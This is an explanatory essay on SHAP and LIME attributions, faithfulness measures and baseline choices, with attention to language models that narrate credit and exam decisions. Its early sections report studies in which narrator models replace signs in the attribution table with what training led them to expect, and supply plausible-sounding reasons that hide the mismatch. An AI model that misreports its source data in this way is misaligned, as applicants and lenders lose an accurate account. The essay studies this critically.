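A language model has learned from its training text what usually matters for loans, exam results and football awards. When a table contradicts these expectations, the model sometimes reports what usually matters instead of what the table contains.

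When *How good is my story?* reversed the tables, 15% to 31% of the original signs reappeared in the narrations, whereas ordinary mistakes would have produced 4%. The narrators mostly followed the reversed order of importance, and only 1% to 6% of the original ranks reappeared. On the credit data, Llama 3 70B got 98.8% of the signs right with the original tables, but 40% of the signs reverted to the originals when the tables were reversed.

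One likely reason for the contrast is that an unusual order of importance rarely sounds absurd. Few readers would object to the claim that a team's fouls mattered more than its goals in one match. It is much harder to write that scoring five goals reduced the team's chances of an award.

Any mistake in copying a reversed sign restores the original, so the rate of sign errors could go up either because narrators followed their expectations or because nonsense in the prompt made them careless. The mistakes clustered on students' past failures, where the reversed table was least believable, which is better evidence that expectations played a part. The restored signs also tended to fit common sense, but this adds little because most of the original signs did too.

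The researchers compare the effect to a known problem in question answering, where a language model answers from facts memorised in training instead of from a passage in the prompt that contradicts them. They cite some indications that better prompts can reduce it.

Van den Bulck and colleagues found the same tendency in unaltered tables. In the German credit data, three feature values sound bad but counted in the applicant's favour according to SHAP: having no checking account, having no or unknown savings, and a credit history labelled "critical". GPT-4o-mini never described them correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 got 80% to 94% of them right. Across all four datasets, the two small narrators presented 51% to 59% of the favourable features as reasons for the unfavourable decision, compared with 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

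The decision can also create an expectation about which way the features point. In the student data, a predicted failure risk of 10% was enough for remedial classes, so a student could be assigned to them even when the strongest features all pointed towards passing. This happened in a third of the cases. The models had to explain why the student needed the classes, but none of the three main features in the table was a reason. Ministral 14B and Mistral Large then described favourable features as risks, including describing students with no failed classes as having a record of past challenges.

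Errors triggered by particular feature values can affect one social group more than another. Van den Bulck and colleagues found 19 significant group differences in the accuracy of the narrations, none of which involved Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1. These two models correctly narrated most of the cases that the smaller models got wrong. They still made some errors, and a sample of 100 people per dataset can miss small differences between groups.

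General knowledge is a poor substitute for the table, even when it is correct. Pratama and Tseng computed attributions for 100 loan applicants and found that the contribution of income had its more common sign in only 53% of cases. A narrator that always wrote "your income lowers your risk" would be wrong about nearly half of them. Pratama and Tseng treat this variation as a sign of instability and link it to their narrator's reversals. But a contribution is measured against a baseline, so even a perfectly stable method would normally give opposite signs to an applicant who earns more than average and one who earns less.

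### When an override helps and what it hides

Suppose the lender's training data contain a coding error, so its model has learned to add points for missed payments. The attribution correctly assigns +9 to missed payments for an applicant who missed several. A narrator that follows common sense writes that the missed payments lowered the score. The applicant reads a sensible but false reason, the loan officer who approves the letter sees nothing to question, and the lender keeps giving better scores to people who don't pay on time.

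An accurate narration would have looked ridiculous, and somebody would probably have investigated. LIME's odd weight for the word "Posting" exposed the flaw in the newsgroup classifier in the same way.

Now suppose the model is sound and subtracts points for missed payments, but the attribution software has a fault and returns +9. The same override produces a true sentence, and the applicant is better off. But the override also hides the implausible +9, which was the best evidence that the software was broken, so the lender has less reason to look for the fault.

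The fault may affect other features too. A narrator's priors are strong for missed payments but probably weaker for years at an address, so it will tend to copy a wrong sign for the address. Readers are just as unlikely to notice that error, so the override corrects only the errors they would have caught themselves.

Suppose the only aim is to give applicants as many true sentences as possible. Let $p$ be the probability that an implausible sign in the table is wrong about the predictive model. A narrator that reverses the sign writes a true sentence with probability $p$, and one that copies it does so with probability $1-p$, so reversing is better only if $p$ is greater than one half.

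The experiments don't measure $p$. In the reversed tables, the researchers made every sign wrong, so $p$ was 1 and each override counted as a repair. Van den Bulck and colleagues took the SHAP table as the truth, which sets $p$ to 0 and makes each override a falsehood. For a real credit model, $p$ depends on the quality of its attributions, which a narrator can't infer from the four numbers in its prompt.

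Even if $p$ were high, silent corrections would be a bad way to deal with faulty software. A lender can learn more by comparing the first draft with the table and recording the mismatches. Some will be ordinary slips, but if the drafts repeatedly contradict the table on the same feature, the lender should find out whether the model or the attribution is behaving strangely there.

A correction loop that keeps only its final text discards this information. In one of the March 2026 cases, the SHAP table listed a lack of family support as a factor in favour of passing, but the first narration described it as a disadvantage. The code compared the two and recorded a sign error, but it could not determine whether the classifier really rewarded a lack of support or the SHAP value was wrong.

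When a narrator copies an odd sign, the reader can at least object to it, but the narrator may make an objection less likely by supplying a reason for the sign. The 2024 researchers tried to detect unreasonable claims with perplexity, a measure of how improbable a piece of text is under a language model. "Exercise is unhealthy" has almost three times the perplexity of "Exercise is healthy". When they rewrote 47 of the narrators' background assumptions by hand to make them less reasonable, perplexity rose for 42. But it did not rise consistently in the narrations of the reversed tables. The researchers suspect this is because the narrators had generated plausible-sounding reasons for the reversed signs.

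The more accurate narrators of 2026 reverse fewer signs, so readers more often see both the model's real oddities and the attribution's errors. In the loan example, an accurate letter would say that missed payments raised the score, whether the lender's model adds those points or the attribution software made a mistake. The lender can only find out which by changing the number of missed payments in the application and running the model again.

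## Does the attribution match the model?

When the lender changes an application and runs the model again, it observes a change in the score. To test the attribution, it also needs to work out what change the attribution implies. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, base a definition of faithfulness on this comparison. An attribution is faithful only relative to a stated set of interventions, such as deleting a feature, and a stated tolerance $\xi$. For every intervention in the set, it must satisfy

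$$|\Delta - \hat{\Delta}| \le \xi$$

where $\Delta$ is the change in the output when somebody makes the intervention and runs the model, and $\hat{\Delta}$ is the change that follows from the attribution alone. Madsen and colleagues call this condition agreement. They add a condition called validity, which requires that the model's training prepared it for the altered inputs. Their own features are the words in a language model's input, but the definition works for a credit model too.

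In the loan example, deleting a feature means replacing the applicant's value with values from the baseline and averaging the resulting scores. These averages are the expected scores given in the first section. Deleting a feature should undo its contribution, so if income contributed −10, deleting it should raise the score by 10 points. The table compares these predicted changes with the observed ones, both for the correct SHAP values and for the faulty software's −6, −5 and −4.

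| Features deleted | Observed change | Predicted from −10, −9, +4 | Predicted from −6, −5, −4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| income | +7 | +10 | +6 |
| missed payments | +6 | +9 | +5 |
| years at address | −4 | −4 | +4 |
| income, missed payments | +19 | +19 | +11 |
| income, years at address | +3 | +6 | +10 |
| missed payments, years at address | +2 | +5 | +9 |
| all three | +15 | +15 | +15 |

The correct SHAP values miss by 3 points in four of the seven rows, because the effects of income and missed payments overlap. They are therefore faithful only if the tolerance is at least 3 points. The faulty values miss by 7 or 8 points in four rows, but they are closer than the correct values in the first two, so a lender who tested only those two deletions would prefer the faulty software.

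### Measuring the error

Infidelity, a measure by Yeh and colleagues that Sarpong and Commey review, averages the squared error over many alterations:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi, f, x) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(I^{\top}\phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Here $I$ is the vector of amounts that the evaluator subtracts from the inputs, $I^{\top}\phi$ is the effect that the attribution predicts, and $f(x) - f(x - I)$ is the actual effect. The formula treats $\phi$ as an effect per unit of input. SHAP values are already in points, so the predicted effect of deleting features is the sum of their contributions. Over the seven rows of the table, the average squared error is 5.1 for the correct values and 32.6 for the faulty ones.

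The result depends on which alterations the lender makes. If the lender deletes only one feature at a time, the best list is −7, −6 and +4, which predicts all three changes exactly. But this list adds up to −9, so it would fail an additivity check. SHAP splits the overlap between income and missed payments, so its values add up to the right total but mispredict some of the single deletions.

Deletion and insertion curves, a common test for image models, use only the attribution's ranking of the features. The deletion curve shows how the model's output changes as features are removed from the input, most important first. The insertion curve starts from a baseline, such as a blurred image, and shows how the output changes as the features are put back in the same order. If the attribution has found the important features, the output falls quickly during deletion and rises quickly during insertion.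 The area under each curve summarises the result, and *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single score.

These curves are identical for the lender's two attributions. Both rank income first, missed payments second and years at address last, so the score goes from 485 to 492, 504 and 500. The wrong sign for years at address doesn't change the curve.

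A good score can also mean less than it seems to. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) optimises the insertion curve directly and then examines the computation inside the model. It interprets a high insertion score only as evidence that the retained pixels are enough to produce the model's confidence along one particular sequence of alterations.

### Inputs the model has never seen

Some deletions create inputs that could not occur. If the program gives a 22-year-old applicant somebody else's 30 years at the same address, the lender's model has to score an impossible person, and nothing in its training determined what that score should be. If the score changes by 12 points, some of the change may come from losing information about the address and some from the unrealistic combination of values. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) discusses this problem for image models and cites a study in which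 the ranking of six attribution methods changed with the values that replaced the deleted pixels.

SHAP commonly calculates contributions from the same kind of impossible inputs. If the evaluator's deletion test uses the same baseline as SHAP, their results can agree closely about a region where there are no applicants. The loan table has this weakness, since the SHAP values and the observed changes come from the same eight expected scores.

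Hooker and colleagues proposed a way to avoid strange inputs. The evaluator removes the highest-ranked features from the whole dataset, trains a new model on what is left, and compares its accuracy with that of a model trained without randomly chosen features. Sarpong and Commey consider this one of the more defensible tests, but every measurement requires training another model. It also tests the new model, which can differ from the original in the features it uses. If occupation closely tracks income, a new credit model can do nearly as well without income, even if the lender's actual model relies on it heavily.

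Another option is to fill the gaps with realistic values from a generative model, but then someone has to check that model too. Madsen and colleagues instead train their language model on text with masked words, so a missing word is a familiar input. They argue that SHAP generally fails their validity condition on models without such training, which would include most credit models. The lender can still test small, realistic changes, such as one fewer missed payment, but it learns only about those changes.

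### Random weights and planted answers

A cruder test checks whether the attribution depends on the model at all. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the learned weights of neural networks with random numbers and recomputed the attributions. An attribution that hardly changes can't describe what the model has learned. Guided backpropagation, a method that highlights parts of an image, failed this test. In a companion test, the evaluator shuffles the correct answers in the training data and trains a model on the result.

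Sarpong and Commey call both tests necessary but not sufficient; a program that printed random numbers would pass them. Their summary of published results contains no evidence on whether LIME or the two most common versions of SHAP pass. It would be hard for SHAP to fail, because its contributions add up to the gap between the prediction and the average, so at least one of them has to change whenever the gap does.

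Evaluators can learn more from a model whose behaviour they already know. They can write the model themselves. They can also plant a shortcut in the training data, confirm that the trained model uses it, and check whether the attribution ranks it near the top. Bastings and colleagues did this with text classifiers, using words as the planted shortcuts. Such a test is informative only about problems that resemble the planted one.

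The known answer used to check an attribution must also describe the model. For example, a model might estimate people's body weight by subtracting the weight of their clothes from a scale reading. Changing the clothing weight changes the output, so an attribution that gives it importance is right about the model. Some researchers would still count this as a mistake if clothing weight alone had no association with body weight.

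An attribution method that works on known models may not work on others. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, note that SHAP has guarantees for linear models and for models that add up one-feature effects, but that people most need explanations for complicated models. Developers can also build discriminatory models whose attributions look harmless, so a harmless-looking attribution doesn't rule out discrimination.

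### Why the right total proves little

Additivity is easy to check, and some researchers use it as their measure of fidelity. Nanduri, Hussain and Bui (2026), in *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation*, describe a system that predicts power-system faults and the energy use of buildings, with a language model as narrator. They define the fidelity of SHAP as

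$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{MSE}\bigl(f(X),\; \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i(X)\bigr)}{\mathrm{Var}(f(X))}$$

where MSE is the mean squared difference between the model's predictions and the totals of the SHAP values, and Var is the variance of the predictions. On fault detection, a neural network scored 1.000 and a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, scored 0.985. Nanduri and colleagues conclude from the perfect score that the explanations are faithful.

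But the individual contributions affect this score only through their sum. In one of the fault-detection cases, the average output is 0.445, and six sensor readings with contributions of −0.13, −0.13, −0.12, −0.09, −0.03 and +0.05 bring it down to about zero. There are 360 ways to distribute these six numbers among the sensors, and all would get the same score. The lender's faulty software would also get a perfect score, because −6, −5 and −4 add up to −15.

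The check is worth running because a low score can reveal a fault or a rough approximation, but a high score rules out only errors that change the total. Sarpong and Commey call the check trivial for methods that satisfy additivity by definition. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) describes additivity as a sort of normalisation.

For LIME, Nanduri and colleagues use a more demanding measure, checking how closely LIME's simple model reproduces the neural network's outputs on altered copies of the input. This does compare the explanation with the network's behaviour, but only on the copies that LIME generates.

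Their system also passes the fidelity and stability scores to the narrator as measures of reliability. The narrator could then write that the explanation is perfectly faithful, and someone checking the text against the prompt would find no error.

### Predicting the model's behaviour

Readers often want to use an attribution to predict something, such as whether a slightly higher income would raise their score. An evaluator can check whether such predictions are correct, as Kim and colleagues did with whole explanations. Unlike the agreement condition, this test lets readers interpret the numbers however they like.

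*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), published by Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, proves a limit on how well any such interpretation can work. Its theorem covers attribution methods that are complete (another word for additive) and linear, meaning that if a model is a sum of simpler models, its attribution is the sum of theirs. SHAP has both properties. The theorem also assumes that the reader's question concerns the model's behaviour near one input, and that the class of possible models is rich enough for this local behaviour to vary while the rest of the model compensates, a requirement neural networks easily meet.

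The idea behind the theorem is easiest to see in a credit model that adds up a separate effect for each feature. Income's SHAP value is then the effect of the applicant's income minus the average income effect in the baseline. Two models could match on both quantities and so give income the same −10. Near the applicant's income, one model could add a point for every extra €1,000 while the other subtracted one. Since the attribution is identical, no way of inferring from it how the score changes with income near that point can be right for both models.

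Suppose a reader has some rule for turning the attribution into a yes or no answer to the question of whether the score would rise. The rule's sensitivity is how often it gives a yes when the score would rise, and its specificity is how often it gives a no when the score would not. Each is the figure for the model on which the rule does worst. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

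A person who ignores the attribution and randomly answers yes 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 30%. That already reaches this limit, so in the worst case the attribution is no better than guessing.

SHAP values can mislead readers even about ordinary models. For example, if $f(x) = x^2$ and the baseline is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the SHAP value at $x = 0.5$ is 0.25 − 0.33 = −0.08, although a slightly larger $x$ would increase the output. The theorem doesn't show that this happens with most models. It also doesn't cover LIME with its usual settings, since LIME's weights need not add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline average.

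The theorem is about methods that have the two properties it names, and about what readers can infer from their output. Sarpong and Commey instead describe it as proof that no method can satisfy a short list of desirable properties, so that methods are bound to disagree. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) emphasises that the theorem relies on complex models, and contrasts it with its own result that ordinary attributions also fail on very simple models with one group of correlated features.

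Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what one wants to know, then running the model repeatedly to find out, which can work better than many attribution methods. Knowing that the model is simple also helps. Günther and colleagues consider all the functions that could be the model, given its prediction for one person, then rule out those that would have produced a different explanation. They call the explanation informative if this leaves a less complex set, measured by how well its functions can fit random noise. SHAP is not informative for decision trees in general, but it is for sufficiently shallow ones.

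Günther and colleagues conclude that an explanation gives people nothing they can use unless the developer also discloses either how simple the model is or how stable the explanation is near the input. They find it hard to imagine that explanations without either disclosure satisfy Article 86 of the EU AI Act. But their standard is strict, because an explanation could answer an applicant's only question and still fail it by leaving the set of possible models as complex as before.

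### Unfaithful or misread

Some critics object to SHAP values even when the software computes them exactly. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) presents functions for which a feature that is irrelevant to the prediction gets a larger value than a relevant one. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) calls a feature relevant if it appears in at least one irreducible rule, which is a set of feature values that guarantees the prediction and contains nothing superfluous. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) extends the objection to regression models, which predict numbers.

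A small example shows how this can happen. Another lender gives every applicant with a guarantor a score of 520. Without a guarantor, applicants score 540 if they have a clean payment record and 460 if they have missed payments. All four combinations are equally common, so the average is 510. For an applicant with a guarantor and a clean record, the SHAP values are 0 for the guarantor and +10 for the record. But having a guarantor is enough to give this applicant a score of 520, whatever their payment record.

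One reply is that the SHAP values correctly measure something else, the average change in the expected score as each feature becomes known. The expected score rises from 510 to 520 if the guarantor becomes known first and falls from 530 to 520 if it becomes known after the clean record, so the average change is zero. Sarpong and Commey take this view of attribution failures in general, which they say occur when people use a method to answer a question it was not designed for.

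Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, respond that they know of no interpretation that would keep such values from misleading decision-makers. They also say their examples disprove a common justification for Shapley values, that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of zero. This part of the dispute is about what "influence" means. The payment record has no influence on the scores of people with guarantors, but it does influence everyone else's, and SHAP averages over both groups.

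Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, distinguish calculating an attribution from interpreting it. They regard an attribution as a statistic that summarises a complicated function, much as a mean summarises a dataset. People often mistake a p-value for the probability that the null hypothesis is true, but that doesn't make the p-value wrong. A p-value does have a valid interpretation, though, and Bordt and colleagues doubt that feature attributions have one. Methods that are all meant to show which features are important give very different answers, so they can't all be measuring the same thing.

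Misreadings are common even among researchers. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) reviewed business research papers that used SHAP or LIME, and classified 42.5% of them as making problematic interpretations. In leading journals, the share was between 14% and 17%. Some papers recommended features with positive average SHAP values, reasoning that these features had positive effects on the outcome. This confuses a feature's effect on the model's prediction with its effect on the actual outcome.

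The definition by Madsen and colleagues makes the disagreement easier to settle because it requires a stated set of interventions. The values 0 and +10 are exactly right as the average change in the expected score when the features become known in random order. The attribution also suggests that an intervention replacing the clean record with missed payments would lower the score, but the score stays at 520. Removing the guarantor would raise it to 540, although the guarantor's contribution is zero.

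Saying that the values have been misread is therefore a reasonable defence of the calculation, but it doesn't help the applicant who receives the narration. The narrator would probably write, "Your clean payment record raised your score by 10 points, and your guarantor made no difference." The applicant would take this to mean that missed payments would have lowered the score, which is false. An accurate sentence would have to mention an average over the orders in which the lender could have learned the two facts, and few applicants are likely to ask about that average.

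## What the baseline does to the story

The sentence "your income lowered your score by 10 points" also leaves out the comparison behind the number, which depends on the baseline somebody chose for the attribution software. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, read a set of SHAP values as the answer to the question "Why f(x) rather than E(f(x))?" For the loan applicant, the question is why the score is 485 rather than the average of 500. A different baseline changes the question, and the correct answers to the two questions can contradict each other.

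### Three ways to treat an absent feature

To calculate $v(S)$, the software needs a rule for filling in the features outside $S$. Sarpong and Commey list three common ones.

The simplest is to copy the missing values from a single reference input $r$:

$$v(S) = f(x_S,\, r_{\bar S})$$

Here $x_S$ is the applicant's values for the features in $S$, and $r_{\bar S}$ is the reference's values for the rest. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) call this Baseline Shapley in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*.

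Interventional SHAP copies the missing values from many cases in the background data $D$, one case at a time, and averages the predictions:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim D}\bigl[f(x_S,\, r_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

These draws ignore what the software already knows about the applicant. Conditional SHAP takes it into account and averages only over cases that share the known features:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

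Suppose the software knows that an applicant is 22 and needs to fill in an income. With a single reference, it uses one person's income. The interventional method uses the incomes of everyone in the background data, including managers in their fifties, while the conditional method uses only the incomes of 22-year-olds. The interventional and conditional methods agree if the features are independent, which is rare in credit data.

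The first two are closely related. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that an interventional SHAP value is the average of the single-reference values, with each background case serving once as the reference. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes the average output as a more intuitive baseline than a single input, which can be arbitrary. But Kumar and colleagues point out that there may be no case whose prediction equals the average, so people who know the subject may not expect that prediction.

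Lundberg and Lee's proof that the Shapley formula is unique doesn't help with this choice, because it takes $v$ as given. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that the variety of possible $v$ makes the uniqueness result meaningless.

### One income, two opposite letters

A simple model shows the effect of the background data. It gives every applicant 450 points plus one point per €1,000 of income, so someone who earns €40,000 scores 490. In a linear model like this one, a feature's contribution is its weight times the difference between its value and the background mean.

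| Background data | Mean income | Average score | Contribution of income | Narration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all applicants | €50,000 | 500 | 40 − 50 = −10 | "Your income lowered your score by 10 points." |
| declined applicants | €30,000 | 480 | 40 − 30 = +10 | "Your income raised your score by 10 points." |

Both attributions add up, since 490 is 500 − 10 and also 480 + 10. Both are right about the model, and each narration matches its attribution, so a sign check would pass both letters. The contradiction disappears if each sentence includes its comparison, because the applicant earns less than the average applicant and more than the average declined applicant. But an applicant receives only one letter and has no reason to suspect the other exists.

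The baseline also affects tests of the attribution. If an evaluator replaces the applicant's income with the incomes of all applicants, the score rises by 10 points on average, and the +10 appears to have the wrong sign. If the evaluator uses the incomes of declined applicants instead, the −10 appears wrong. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, trace many conflicts between faithfulness tests to such choices. They argue that "accurately represents the model" doesn't specify which comparisons to make, and that developers have to justify the comparisons by the explanation's purpose and the setting in which people use it.

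Lenders in the United States already face this choice, because they must be able to state the principal reasons for turning down an application. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) notes that neither the statutes nor the regulation properly defines a principal reason. The official commentary on the regulation describes several methods of selecting reasons, including comparing the applicant with all applicants or with those who scored at or slightly above the passing score.

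Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, show that even two groups of passing applicants can yield different reasons when used as baselines. One applicant in their simulated credit data has a recent serious late payment and uses 53% of the available revolving credit (credit cards, for example). When the baseline is a broad sample of applicants who only just passed, the late payment contributes most to the gap in scores. When the baseline is passing applicants with more similar payment histories, who use 27% of their revolving credit on average, credit use contributes most. A narrator that accurately reported the main reason would advise this applicant to work on a different problem in each case.

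The contributions in this case add up exactly to the average gap between the applicant and the chosen group. Sudjianto and Burakov stress that this doesn't show the group is appropriate. Shanklin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about a US bank's proposed procedure, which selects reasons by ranking their average Baseline Shapley contributions. The setting supports some of the choices in that procedure, but the procedure's mathematical properties can't justify the others.

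Choosing the baseline freely can be useful. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest comparing a declined applicant with a baseline that has the same values for everything the applicant can't change, such as age. Age then gets a contribution of exactly zero, and the explanation contains only things the applicant could act on. But age gets zero even if the model penalises young people heavily. A narrator that writes "your age made no difference" is accurate about the attribution, but a regulator who read the sentence as a statement about the model would draw the wrong conclusion.

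### Credit for a feature the model never reads

The choice between interventional and conditional SHAP can matter even when both use the same data. Suppose a model outputs the applicant's income, so $f(x) = x_1$. The application form also records the average house price in the applicant's neighbourhood, $x_2$, which the model does not use. Both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The applicant is one standard deviation above average on both, so $x_1 = x_2 = 1$. The model's output for this applicant is 1, and its average output is 0.

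| Features known | $v$, interventional | $v$, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| income | 1 | 1 |
| house price | 0 | 0.8 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The two methods differ only when the house price is known and the income isn't. The interventional method draws incomes from the whole population, where the mean income is 0. The conditional method draws them from people in similarly expensive neighbourhoods, where the mean is 0.8, given a correlation of 0.8.

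With two features there are two orders, each with a weight of one half. The interventional values are 1 for income and 0 for the house price. The conditional values are

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(1 - 0) + \tfrac12(1 - 0.8) = 0.6, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(0.8 - 0) + \tfrac12(1 - 1) = 0.4$$

An accurate narration of the conditional values would be, "Your income was the main reason for your high score, and house prices in your neighbourhood also raised it." The ranks and signs match the table, and the contributions add up to 1. But if the lender changes the house price on the form and runs the model again, the output stays the same. The applicant has read that the lender takes the neighbourhood into account, which is false.

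The conditional values also depend on which features the software lists. If it lists only income, income gets the full 1. Adding the house price, which has no effect on the output, reduces income's share to 0.6.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues found the same effect in health data on 25,535 Americans. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added body mass index, which the model didn't use, to the conditional explanation, it received credit and the other features became relatively less important, whereas the interventional explanation gave it zero credit.

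### True to the model or true to the data

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional expectation, but their general-purpose program drew the missing values without regard to the known ones, as an approximation that assumes independent features. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue that the approximation was right and the definition was wrong. They wanted to stop other researchers from trying to improve SHAP with better estimates of the conditional expectation.

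Their argument is about causes. A person's real income and neighbourhood may influence each other or have a common cause, but the numbers that somebody enters into a model don't. They affect only the output. To find out what one input does, an evaluator should therefore set it to the applicant's value and leave the distribution of the other inputs alone, which is what the interventional formula does. In causal notation,

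$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$$

where $Y$ is the model's output and $do$ marks a value that somebody sets instead of merely observing. The calculation requires no knowledge of causes in the outside world, because the inputs' influence on the output is the only causal relation involved.

Janzing and colleagues also compared the two methods on linear models. They defined a feature's true contribution as its weight times its distance from the mean, which is the interventional value itself, and the interventional values came much closer to it than the conditional ones. The experiment shows how far conditional values can depart from that standard, but not whether the standard is right.

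Sundararajan and Najmi object to conditional SHAP because it violates an axiom they call Dummy, which requires zero credit for any feature the model doesn't use. Their linear model of diabetes progression used only three of ten features, but the conditional method gave credit to the other seven. An auditor who saw such numbers for a protected attribute could wrongly conclude that the model uses it.

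Some of the odd values come from a shortage of data. The most direct way to calculate a conditional expectation is to average over the training rows that match the applicant. If no other row shares any of the applicant's values, only the applicant's own row matches once the first feature is known. That feature then gets the whole gap between the prediction and the average, and averaging over all orders gives every feature the same share. Sundararajan and Najmi show that accepting near matches reduces the problem, but the attributions then depend on how near a match has to be.

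Chen and colleagues defend both methods, each for a different purpose. They call interventional values "true to the model" because these credit only features the model uses, and conditional values "true to the data" because these spread credit over features that carry the same information. They test each claim on a suitable case.

For the first, they trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's features by interventional and by conditional SHAP value, then set up to ten of them to their averages, one at a time. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the interventional ranking. This was almost bound to happen, because setting a feature to its mean in a logistic regression changes the log odds of default by exactly that feature's interventional value. The test still illustrates the practical difference, since someone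 who follows the conditional ranking may change features that the model ignores.

For the second claim, the researchers used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a Lasso regression, which tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 genes than the interventional one, because it also gave credit to genes that the Lasso had dropped. A biologist choosing genes for further study has little interest in which ones a particular model used. But interventional values did about as well when the researchers fitted an elastic net, a regression that spreads weight over correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while the preparation for the conditional values took six hours.

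Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22. Conditional SHAP needs a second model of how the features are related, and its results depend on which features are included. Interventional SHAP runs the model on impossible inputs, such as the 22-year-old with 30 years at one address. The causal argument doesn't solve this problem, because a lender may not care what the model does with such a person.

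A nonzero value for a feature the model doesn't read can still be informative. If a lender removes ethnicity from the application but keeps the postcode, interventional SHAP gives ethnicity a value of zero, however closely the postcode tracks it. Conditional SHAP can reveal the connection, which Chen and colleagues consider an advantage, though they note that an ordinary correlation analysis can also find it. The value of 0.4 for the house price therefore tells us that the model's output is related to the price, but it is misleading if taken to mean that the model reads the price.

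Later researchers tried to separate these meanings. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) uses knowledge of real-world causes to divide a feature's effect into a direct part and an indirect part that passes through other features. If living in an expensive neighbourhood raised people's incomes, the house price would keep its value of 0.4, all of it indirect. If instead people with high incomes move to expensive neighbourhoods, changing the house price would not change income, and the values would be 1 and 0 again. The drawback is that the method requires knowing which of these explanations is true.

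*RelShap* (2026) covers features computed from other features. In its linear example, respecting the dependency moves half of the derived feature's contribution to the feature it came from. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) presents a decomposition that combines the interventional and conditional values. In the income example, the two values differ by −0.4 for income and +0.4 for the house price, which is the credit that moves because of the correlation.

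The dispute continues. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) describes an "ongoing debate", while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) states that the conditional version has become standard. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) bases the choice on the question being asked, as Chen and colleagues did. It describes the conditional version as relevant to asking which features carry information about the prediction, rather than what happens when somebody intervenes on them.

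For a letter about a credit decision, the case for the interventional version is stronger. An applicant who reads that something "raised your score" will take it as a statement about the lender's model, which is what interventional values describe. Sudjianto and Burakov make a similar distinction in credit scoring. They measure how much a characteristic reveals about the risk of default once the rest of the record is known, but they don't accept this measure as a reason for a refusal. For them, a reason has to explain the difference in scores between the applicant and a chosen set of applicants who passed.

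### What the narrator knows about the baseline

A narrator can mention the right comparison only if the prompt contains it. The prompt in *How good is my story?* includes a SHAP table that lists each feature's name, SHAP value, value in the case being explained, average over the training data, and short description. In a football example, a team has 8 shots, the average is 12.3, and the SHAP value is −0.051. The narration describes the number of shots as low "compared to the average" and says this reduced the team's chances of an award.

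This works if the training data were also SHAP's background data. But the column of averages is a separate calculation, and nothing in the table shows which cases SHAP used. Suppose the lender computes SHAP values against declined applicants and gives the narrator the averages for all applicants. The row for income then contains a value of €40,000, an average of €50,000 and a contribution of +10. A narrator that uses all three will write something like this:

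> Your income of €40,000 is below the average of €50,000, and this raised your score by 10 points.

Every number comes from the prompt, but the applicant will conclude that the lender rewards low incomes. The letter would pass the usual checks of rank, sign and feature value, because they don't cover the average or the link between the two halves of the sentence. If the narrator wrote "lowered" instead, which is correct when the comparison is with all applicants, a correction loop would change it back.

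A lender can also create a mismatch while trying to help. Van den Bulck and colleagues give their narrators the averages for accepted applicants, which are useful for advice on what to change. If half of all applicants are declined, the accepted ones in the income example earn €70,000 on average. An applicant earning €60,000 is below that average but above the overall average of €50,000. If SHAP uses all applicants as its background, the narrator has to explain how an income €10,000 below the only average in its prompt added 10 points.

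Using the same data for both calculations solves the problem for linear models but not for all models. SHAP starts from the average prediction, which can differ from the prediction for an average person. Kumar and colleagues use the model $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$ with a standard normal input to make a point about advice. Its average prediction is 0, but its prediction for the average input, $x = 0$, is 1, so somebody who is exactly average gets a contribution of +1. Describing that contribution as "compared with the average applicant" would be wrong even with matched data, because it measures the distance from the average score.

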